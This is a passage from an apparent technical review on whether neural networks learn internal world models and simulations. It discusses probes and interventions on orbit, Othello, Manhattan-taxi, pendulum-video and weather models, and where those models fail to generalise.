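Plain coordinates and noise allowed Liu and colleagues to examine whether the network fits an ellipse or computes the force. They trained transformers with context windows that held different numbers of past positions. They then used linear probes to look for the force's strength and two components, and for the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

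| Past positions the network sees | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions also made better forecasts. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out their errors, whereas a force calculated from two points is sensitive to errors in both. The training loss therefore favoured the ellipse. To get a network that represents the force precisely, the researchers had to withhold information that would have improved its predictions. Undisturbed orbits like these are exact ellipses, so a network that fits an ellipse has not missed anything in its data.

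The force result of 0.999 is also weaker than it looks. In the step-by-step formula for the orbit, the acceleration equals the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, divided by the square of the time step. If a network's activations contain its two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can get a good estimate of the force from these three positions, even if the network never computed the force as a separate quantity. The ellipse result does not have this weakness, because the axes of an ellipse are not a weighted sum of a few positions. But both results come from probes, which test only whether a quantity can be decoded from the activations.

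Two positions also cannot be enough in the original data from Vafa and colleagues, where the star's mass varied by a factor of ten and a predictor had to infer it from how the path bends. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so position alone determines the acceleration in their data. In the weekly records, each step bends the path by less than a hundredth of a bin, so the mass can be inferred only from a long history. A predictor therefore almost has to use the whole path there.

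In their ICML 2026 summary, Liu and colleagues write that without the right built-in assumptions, the correct model "is impossible to learn". Their experiments support the narrower claim that a network with a long memory tends to learn the ellipse when trained on undisturbed orbits. They speculate that a force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. Training on orbits disturbed by a passing star would be a more direct way to get a network to learn the force.

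### Teaching the network physics during training

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve orbit predictors by giving them physical information during training. They used the same 7,000 bins and a transformer of almost the same size, but only 100,000 training orbits, each with one planet. The network took 32 records as input and generated the next 128.

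In one version, the network also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which is proportional to x·v_y − y·v_x and stays constant along an orbit. The researchers ignored this extra output when they generated forecasts. Averaged over five training runs, the extra task reduced the mean squared error of the predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. Most of that drop comes from two runs that did poorly without the extra task, and the median fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. A control task with a quantity that is not conserved did better than angular momentum in two of the five runs, so it is unclear whether conservation helped.

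Training the network to output the force did not improve its forecasts of undisturbed orbits. The average error over three runs was 4.9, compared with 1.1 for plain next-token prediction, but the runs varied too much to conclude that force training does harm. Building geometry into the network worked better. When Christou and colleagues added a component that proposes the next displacement from the distance and relative motion between bodies, the error was 0.06, compared with 0.20 for an otherwise similar network.

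The researchers also added a second planet that exerted no force on the first, so the first planet's true path did not change. In a network that predicts positions relative to the star, the error for the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about as bad as assuming that the planet never moves. The geometric component made the failure far worse. These networks had been trained on only one planet at a time, and what they learned about its motion did not carry over to sequences that listed two. Running the network separately on each planet solved the problem, but this relied on the researchers' own knowledge that the planets move independently.

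### Does failed transfer mean there is no simulation?

Vafa and colleagues define a learned world model by how a network generalises to new tasks, and by that definition their network had not learned Newtonian mechanics. This doesn't settle whether the network contains a simulation in the sense of decoding, updating and intervention. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a force test measures the network and the fine-tuning procedure together. A network could track a planet's ellipse perfectly and still fail the test if gradient descent found a quicker way to fit the labels than using the ellipse.

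Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is what happened. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network's weights and trained only a linear readout on its activations. The readout recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance. In their tests on physical systems outside the training range, such readouts could correlate with the true quantities at above 0.90, and fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbit network, fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most. These layers no longer tracked quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five formulas found earlier contained a mass but no distance.

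The frozen readout is still limited evidence for a simulation. The inverse-square dependence needs only the planet's distance from the star, which describes its position, not its motion. Other frozen readouts have failed. Christou and colleagues trained linear readouts of the acceleration on four of their networks, and the errors were between 0.987 and 0.994 on a scale where predicting zero acceleration scores 1. Their networks had less training data and much lighter stars, so the two results don't contradict each other. The failed readouts do show that a network can forecast orbits fairly well without a linear readout of acceleration that works on new systems.

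In the same study, training with angular momentum cut the average forecast error to about a sixth but did not help the network learn forces from a few labels. The average agreement in direction between predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect and 0 is unrelated, was 0.29 both with and without angular momentum. This suggests that how well a network simulates an orbit does not determine how well it learns forces.

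Some readers drew much stronger conclusions from the original experiment. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* described AI models as "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models. The experiment cannot show that, because it tested one network trained on undisturbed orbits. Vafa was more careful in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

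A useful control would be a network known to simulate orbits, such as one with weights set by hand to fit ellipses. The oracle can't serve as this control because it receives the state directly and has no layers to retrain. If the hand-built network also produced wrong forces after the same fine-tuning, the test could not distinguish a simulator from a heuristic predictor. If it produced the right forces, the trained network's failure would be much stronger evidence that it does not simulate orbits.

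## Transformers trained on board games, maps and artificial worlds

Several different programs predict an undisturbed orbit equally well, so good predictions reveal little about a network's method. Board games and street maps make cleaner tests because they have finitely many possible states and researchers know the exact rules. The orbit networks also received the planet's position in every record, while game and map training sequences usually list only the moves, so the network has to infer the state from them.

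### An Othello board that researchers could read and edit

A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

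The researchers then trained a small two-layer probe to read the colour of each square from the transformer's activations. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a transformer with random weights. To test whether the transformer used this information, they changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per board on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

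A two-layer probe leaves some doubt, because a powerful decoder can do part of the computation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt. Linear probes for black and white discs were right only 75% of the time, but linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Working out the disc's colour also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts. Once discs were described as "mine" or "yours", adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

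Both studies checked only the move right after an edit, so they don't show that the network updates a stored board from one move to the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying the game that way would take as many layers as there are moves. The network has only eight layers, so it has to reconstruct the board by a quicker method.

Networks trained on Othello seem to track the board with many small rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from earlier work. One neuron fires when a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, an error that later layers correct. Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree based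 on the state of the board. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network stayed accurate when these neurons were replaced with their trees, but became much less accurate when they were deleted. However, switching off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal rarely removed nearly all of that move's probability, so other mechanisms must support the same prediction.

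The network also uses shortcuts. In the second half of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions in this phase.

The Othello network therefore represents the right state and uses it, but computes that state with many local rules. This can still count as a simulation of the board, because the working definition requires correct states and updates, not a short program. However, the network is more likely to fail in rare positions, where a local rule may be missing, than a program that checks all eight directions from any square. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that transformers trained on several variants of the game also encode the board linearly.

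### Taxi rides through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a ride's start and destination, followed by the directions taken, such as north or southeast. The researchers trained separate networks on shortest routes, on "noisy" shortest routes (the shortest after random changes to the street lengths), and on random walks. Nearly 100% of each network's top predictions were legal turns. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs.

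But legal next moves are weak evidence that a network tracks the state correctly. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network gives a reasonable probability to the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. Their distinction test uses routes that lead to different places, and checks whether the network separates them by continuations that are legal from only one.

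The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors could not explain the result. When the researchers forced detours by choosing the least likely legal turn 10% of the time, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 6%.

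Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. A decoder made from the average activations at each intersection identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also replaced the vector for the current intersection with the vector for another one close to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn was usually the one that reached the destination from the substituted intersection. The network had also learned streets. For 77% of them, when the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and supplied a turn, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other.

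Unlike the grid transformers described earlier, this network also keeps a running record of the position. Erasing earlier positions from its activations made the current position harder to decode, while erasing the earlier moves did not. The network therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions for a simulation.

Its implied map looked so bad because the vectors for different intersections overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens. Another intersection's vector can then become the strongest, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. In each of 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, both routes decoded to the right intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of errors later, along the continuations. When Beckmann and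 colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so the weak position signal may not be the only cause.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so when the network confuses them, its next turn is often still legal. The inductive bias probe found similar grouping by legal moves, which seemed to show that a world model was missing, but the random-walk network has both this grouping and an accurate map.

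The networks trained on shortest routes do not have such a map:

| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% forced detours | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% |

The random-walk dataset was also the largest, at 4.7 billion tokens, but the kind of route probably matters more than the amount of data. The noisy routes contained 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the shortest routes, and gave no better results. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a network can predict such routes well without learning what to do after one. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost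 perfectly and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Changing the training loss has helped much less. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the shortest routes to train networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later activations. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and with 1% random detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

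### Recovered algorithms and recovered heuristics

In some small networks, researchers have identified a complete algorithm. The network that learned addition modulo 113, described earlier, turns each number *a* into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers *k*. It gets the cosine of the sum of two angles from the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer *c* then receives a score that adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the values of *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle returns to the start.

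In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some other networks trained on the same sums average the two points on the circle and use the direction of the midpoint, instead of multiplying sines and cosines. Small changes in a network's design or its random starting weights could determine which method it learned.

Training runs also differ when the task is to track shuffled objects, like the cups discussed earlier. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to output the arrangement after every shuffle. To trace the computation, they changed the first shuffle in the input, restored some of the original activations, and checked whether the original answer returned. They found that models learned one of two algorithms. The first is the method described earlier, which combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs. The second works out whether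 the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then combines shuffles to find the rest. The second algorithm was often less reliable on long sequences. Which one a model learned depended largely on chance, though training on a suitable intermediate task could steer it. They found no evidence that any model simulated the shuffles one at a time.

A study of a physical system found something closer to step-by-step simulation. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers on a mass that swings on a spring without friction. Given the mass's position *x* and velocity *v* at each record, the network had to predict both at the next. The exact rule is

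next x = x · cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) · sin(ωΔt)

next v = v · cos(ωΔt) − ωx · sin(ωΔt)

where ω measures how fast the mass swings. Both ω and the time step Δt varied between sequences, so the network had to infer the coefficients from earlier records. The researchers compared this rule with two standard approximations. Probes could recover the coefficients of all three, but they recovered those of the exact rule best, and the accuracy of the network's predictions was most closely tied to how well it encoded them. This doesn't fully separate the methods, because all the coefficients depend on the same ω and Δt. Kantamneni and colleagues also report causal evidence for the exact rule. In a simpler test task, though, editing the equivalent coefficient fully worked in only 4 of 25 networks.

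Other networks learn methods that work only on inputs like those in their training data. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that shallow transformers can learn to output the states of many finite automata without computing them one at a time. But a network that had learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones could fail when the strings got longer or contained a different share of ones.

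In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with what they called a bag of heuristics. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. Together they often make the right answer the most likely one. A 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a more orderly method in three language models, which represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much like the modular addition network. The two findings may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, since neurons that respond to simple patterns could together carry out an approximate rotation.

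### Learning the relation between two actions

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks discover a general rule when they could memorise its consequences instead. Each of their artificial worlds has 1,024 numbered states and a few actions. Taking an action in any state leads to one other state. In one world, the action L leads from each state to a randomly chosen partner, and R undoes L, so if L leads from state 5 to state 900, R leads from 900 to 5. The training data leave out 5% of the transitions. These can all be deduced from the remaining transitions and the rule, but the network is not given the rule.

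The researchers trained networks in two ways on short paths, usually of two actions. In next-state training, the network receives the true state after each action and predicts the next one. In compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the actions, and must predict the state after each action. Both methods use the same paths, none of which contains a held-out transition.

With next-state training, the networks learned every transition in the data but did no better than chance on the held-out ones. This was true of transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a running state as recurrent networks do. Enlarging a transformer from 0.33 million to 5.6 million weights made no difference, and neither did using a larger world of 8,192 states or training for more steps. With compositional training, accuracy on held-out transitions averaged 96% across three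 rules: one action undoes another, two actions give the same result in either order, or two actions in a row equal a third.

The failure of next-state training fits the earlier point that log loss does not count the length of the model. A world with two actions has only 2,048 transitions, and even the smallest network has room to store them separately. Storing them gives the same training loss as learning the rule, so the loss doesn't favour the rule. Compositional training seems to make the general solution easier to find, perhaps because the network must represent the hidden state in a form that the next action can use. Memorising is still possible, since a world with two actions has at most 4,096 paths of length two. Transformers still learned the general rule late, needing 16,000 steps to get half of the held-out transitions right, although they learned all the training ones within 1,200.

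Networks often failed by treating two actions as the same. When the next-state networks were wrong about where an action leads, 64% of their answers were the state that another action leads to, although the two actions led to different states almost everywhere in the data. Next-state training succeeded only in worlds where two actions were identical.

Neither method taught networks periodicity, the rule that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start. Paths of up to eight actions did not help, though they were long enough to include complete loops. The cause is unclear. Compositional training also needed many examples of a rule. In one world, accuracy on held-out transitions was 93% with 922 examples in the data and 2% with 31.

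### Conclusions that depend on other conclusions

Some missing transitions follow directly from the data, while others require inferring another missing transition first. Suppose that applying F and R in either order gives the same result. If F leads from 1 to 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3, then F must lead from 3 to 2. If one of those three transitions is also missing, the network needs another round of inference. Detkov and Thomson counted the rounds each held-out transition requires and trained transformers for up to ten times as long as before.

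With two-action paths, accuracy was 95% after one round, 49% after two, 15% after three and 5% after four, and no better than chance from the fifth round on. Four-action paths raised accuracy for the second round to 95%, but accuracy on the hardest transitions levelled off at about 20%. The networks learned the transitions in order of difficulty. Only 3% of their correct answers came before they had the facts needed to derive them, compared with 11% in a control that shuffled transitions of the same difficulty. This suggests that the networks build on their own earlier conclusions, though slowly and with many errors.

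The same contrast appears in a simulated 3D environment. An agent moves left, right, forward or back, and a transformer predicts what it will see next. Opposite moves cancel and the order of two moves doesn't matter, except where the agent bumps into something. The researchers scored the network by which image in the dataset it rated most likely:

| Training | Opposite moves | Order of moves |
|---|---|---|
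| Shifting the pixels, without a network | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate images shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate images hidden | 83% | 93% |

Visual similarity may account for much of the score when the images are shown. When the network predicted numbered locations instead of images, its accuracy fell to chance with the intermediate locations shown, but was 94% and 98% with them hidden.

For the language version, Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One set of sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other set left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Accuracy on unseen facts averaged 1% when the middle person was named, but was 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors when that person was left out. The grandparent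 result partly reflects a shortcut, since "parent's parent" almost states the answer. In an artificial world, removing such shortcuts from the data reduced accuracy from 92% to 50%.

Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent. Parents often have several children, so "child" isn't the exact inverse of "parent". In artificial family trees, compositional training reached 99% when every parent had one child, but only 63% when each had a 10% chance of a second.

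### When showing the intermediate states helps

Recording the intermediate states made parity easy to learn, when it had been nearly hopeless without them. But in Detkov and Thomson's worlds, including those states in the inputs kept networks from learning the general rule. These results conflict less than they seem to, because compositional training removes the states only from the inputs and keeps them as targets, so the loss still corrects the network after every action. The parity networks that failed had only the final answer as a target. The models that learned to track shuffles were set up as in compositional training, with actions as inputs and states as targets. In the language version, the two-step sentences omit the middle person, but the training data also include each single-step fact.

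The tests also measure different things. Each step of parity combines two bits, so there are only four cases, and training covers all of them. The hard part is finding the right sequence of steps, which the recorded states supply. In the artificial worlds, each step looks up one of about 2,000 separate facts, and the test requires facts that are missing from the training data. The recorded states make the known facts easier to memorise but do nothing to make the network connect them.

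Hiding the states is also riskier over long computations than over Detkov and Thomson's paths, most of which had two to four actions. Over dozens of steps, a network may not have enough layers to compute every hidden state, and early errors can make later states wrong, as they did in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiment.

Training on recorded orbits resembles next-state training, but similar states of a planet lead to similar next states, so a network can generalise to new positions without connecting separate facts. The spring networks, whose input included every earlier position and velocity, predicted new sequences accurately.

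## Weather, protein, video and language models tested for learned dynamics

Weather, proteins and video are closer to what people want networks to simulate than board games and idealised orbits are, but most networks trained on them are not next-token predictors. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about next-token prediction. They do show whether a network can learn dynamics from data when its training loss contains no equations of motion.

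| Kind of model | What it learns to produce | Next-token predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Video models | A clean clip, from a noisy one | No |
| Weather models | The state of the atmosphere some hours later | No, they output maps of numbers |
| Co-folding models | The 3D structure of a protein with other molecules | No, and the output has no time in it |
| Time-series models | The next values of a measured quantity | Some are |
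| Language models | The next token of text | Yes, though later training adds other goals |

### A lamp in an earthquake

In the most detailed of these tests, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on computer-made clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The ceiling moves from side to side, which makes the lamp swing. Each generator receives the first frame, along with the ceiling's motion as both numbers and a video with the lamp hidden, and has to produce 12 seconds of video.

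The generators learn by flow matching. The training program mixes a compressed clip with random noise, and the network estimates the difference between the clip and the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, with no term specific to pendulums. The generators produce two seconds of video at a time, taking the last two seconds of their own output as input, so a long video is a rollout much like a language model's.

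The 5,206 training videos showed lamps in eight shapes and at five lengths, shaken by 91 recorded earthquakes as felt in 15 simulated buildings. Before this training, no generator produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards the best one, Wan, had an average error of 18.7 mm, less than a pixel, on 400 new cases. The researchers also halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through, and Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately.

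The true motion obeys

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

where θ is the lamp's angle, u the position of the ceiling, L the lamp's effective length, ω its natural frequency and ζ a small amount of friction. Each prime stands for a rate of change. A small average error doesn't show that a generator follows this equation, because most swings in the data are small, and for small swings a simpler equation works almost as well. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects separately:

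| Tier | Effect | Size in the training data, relative to the swing | Generators that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | The lamp rises along an arc as it swings | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

The sizes are shares of squared displacement. The third effect follows from sin θ being smaller than θ, which weakens the pull back to the middle on wide swings. For a swing that starts at angle θ₀ (in radians), the period is approximately

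T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ₀²/16)

A one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth from 10° and 2.15 seconds from 60°. To test whether video generators reproduce this difference, the researchers kept the ceiling still, showed each generator two seconds of a true swing, and let it continue from the point of release. Five generators lengthened the period for the wider swing, by 60% to 132% of the correct increase. To check whether they had copied the period from the two seconds they saw, the researchers substituted a false swing that ended in the same frame but had the period of a narrow swing, and the effect shrank only slightly.

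The model learned the effect even though it makes up only 0.74% of the signal on average, which seems a weak incentive. Most of that average comes from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swings beyond 45°, where the effect is easier to see. These windows are also 10,000 times as common as the almanac entries in the earlier calculation, which made up one token in a million.

### Knowing the law, finding the state and passing it on

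Most of the generators failed when Li and colleagues gave them a single frame of a lamp at 60° instead of two seconds of video. The lamp should fall and start to swing, but in the videos from Hunyuan and Helios it hung motionless in mid-air in all 40 trials. Only Wan reproduced the longer period of a wide swing, and only in three of four sets of trials with different random noise. When given two seconds of video, however, Hunyuan showed the lamp swinging at once, with a correctly lengthened period.

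Hunyuan had evidently learned the law but could not infer the state from a still frame, which shows the lamp's position but not its velocity. In every training video the lamp started at rest, hanging straight down, so a lamp at rest at 60° was new. From 10° and 20°, close to the starting position in training, all six generators nearly always produced a swing.

Even with the right law and starting state, a long video goes wrong if the state isn't carried forward accurately. The friction is so low that a swing lasts about a minute, so each two-second window has to take position and velocity from the frames before it. Replacing those earlier frames with true ones removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first window. Freezing them on the last frame, which removed the velocity, increased the errors about tenfold. Most of the error in a long video therefore came from passing on a slightly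 wrong state.

The generators did not behave as if they were retrieving stored clips. Wan and three others could extrapolate to lamps shorter or longer than any in training. Wan's median error in effective length was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. When a scene had two or three lamps, each swung at its own period. The researchers also gave Wan false numbers for the length, which would have changed the period by 17% if Wan had used them. The median change was only 0.31%, because Wan took the length from the picture.

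Some of this ability came from earlier training on ordinary video. Two networks trained from scratch on the lamp clips had about half Wan's error on familiar scenes and learned the longer period too. But when given three lamps, these networks merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp was in every training clip.

Sudden events were harder. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Wan on videos of lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks on the floor. The block should lose speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos it lost only 31% of the correct amount. A better history reduced the overall error but didn't fix this, so an average score can improve while a physical effect remains wrong.

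Li and colleagues judge only behaviour, counting a law as learned if the videos obey it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. Passing this test is stronger evidence for a pendulum than it was for undisturbed orbits, because the changes to the shaking ruled out a method that merely continues a curve. It is still unknown whether any activations hold the pendulum's angle and velocity.

### How well weather models forecast

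AI weather models come closer to next-token prediction. They take maps of the atmosphere's current wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, predict the maps for some hours later, and use that prediction as the next input. They are trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of about 40 years of weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They could therefore partly learn that model's dynamics instead of the atmosphere's.

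These models now forecast better than the leading physics-based systems in many respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states. Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilities than the ensemble for the storm's location in about 90% of the 41 tropical cyclones scored from 2025, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak.

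Record-breaking weather is a harder test because the training data contain nothing as extreme for that place and month. Earlier in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had reported that AI models underestimate records, by more when the old record is broken by a wider margin. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this shows a failure to extrapolate. The models in Zhang's study output a single forecast, which is roughly an average over possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow has a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 43 °C, the mean is more than two degrees too low, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

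Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four models that output many possible outcomes. These beat the European ensemble on heat and cold records from 2022 at almost every lead time from two to ten days, but their advantage on wind records shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for heat in every region it considered. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models tend to do better when a test counts only extremes that happened, and AI models when it penalises false alarms heavily.

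### Disturbing the atmosphere

Good forecasts don't reveal how a network makes them, so Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave the model Pangu-Weather conditions unlike any in its training data. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally change this state, so at every step they subtracted the change it made to the undisturbed average:

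next **x** = N(**x**) − [N(**x̄**) − **x̄**] + **f**

N is the network, **x̄** is the average atmosphere, and **f** is an optional disturbance such as extra heating. Without a disturbance, the average atmosphere stays constant, so any change after one is added is the network's response to it.

One experiment added an area of low pressure about 5 km up but left the air still. Air should start to flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low instead of filling it. After one hour, the model's predicted wind was about 5 metres per second and blew inward. After three hours it had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. On the equator, where the turning effect vanishes, the air flowed straight toward the centre.

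In another experiment, researchers placed lows of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. Lows weaker than about 5 hectopascals (the usual unit of air pressure) didn't intensify, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour, a strong low decayed, as it should, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water.

Hakim and Masanam had expected local disturbances to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevents it. Their mostly qualitative results are good evidence that the learned dynamics work outside the training data, but they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model for comparison.

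*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a later test, which gave four models perfect values for one variable partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether their other variables improved too. In the two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, the correction spread sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this mostly fails. The four models responded very differently, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

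Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, broke the activations of DeepMind's GraphCast into separate features and deleted one that followed the grid on which the network does its calculations. The forecasts got worse, although the feature had no ordinary physical meaning. A simulator inside a network may therefore depend on quantities that physicists would not look for, and a feature that matches a physical quantity may matter little to the forecast.

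### Removing the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure of a weather model. The researchers trained FourCastNet on different versions of the same data. One version left out every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. A control version left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. The researchers then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms, which have pressures below 970 hPa.

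The networks trained on strong storms predicted them fairly well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their 255 forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in their reduced training data, they predicted that it would weaken toward the range in that data. They were just as good as the other networks at predicting ordinary weather and the paths of the same storms.

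Nothing in the equations of air motion would keep a cyclone's forecast pressure from falling below about 988 hPa. But the networks had not simply memorised storms. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks could still forecast many strong storms there, apparently by using what they had learned from other oceans. The data also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, which get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing water. These did not help the networks forecast tropical storms stronger than any they had trained on.

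These findings are compatible with the good results on heat records, because a temperature that breaks the March record in one place may be common elsewhere, so the network may have seen similar weather, while Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data. FourCastNet is also an older design that outputs a single forecast. The newer models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success in 2025 doesn't show that they would have succeeded without those examples.

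Sun and colleagues also checked a physical balance. At a distance r from the centre of a cyclone, above the layer of air slowed by the ground, the wind speed V should satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is the strength of gravity and Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure. The right side combines the centrifugal effect and the effect of the Earth's rotation, f. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts broke this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. A network can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well without reproducing the balance of forces in it.

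The newer models do better on a related test. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, after a correction for overall differences in each. FGN did so even though its loss scores every variable at every place separately and so does not directly reward getting the relationship right.

### Weather models that run backwards

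Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained weather models to predict yesterday's weather from today's and got useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air. Running the equations backwards therefore amplifies every small error, and the values computed by a physics-based program grow without limit.

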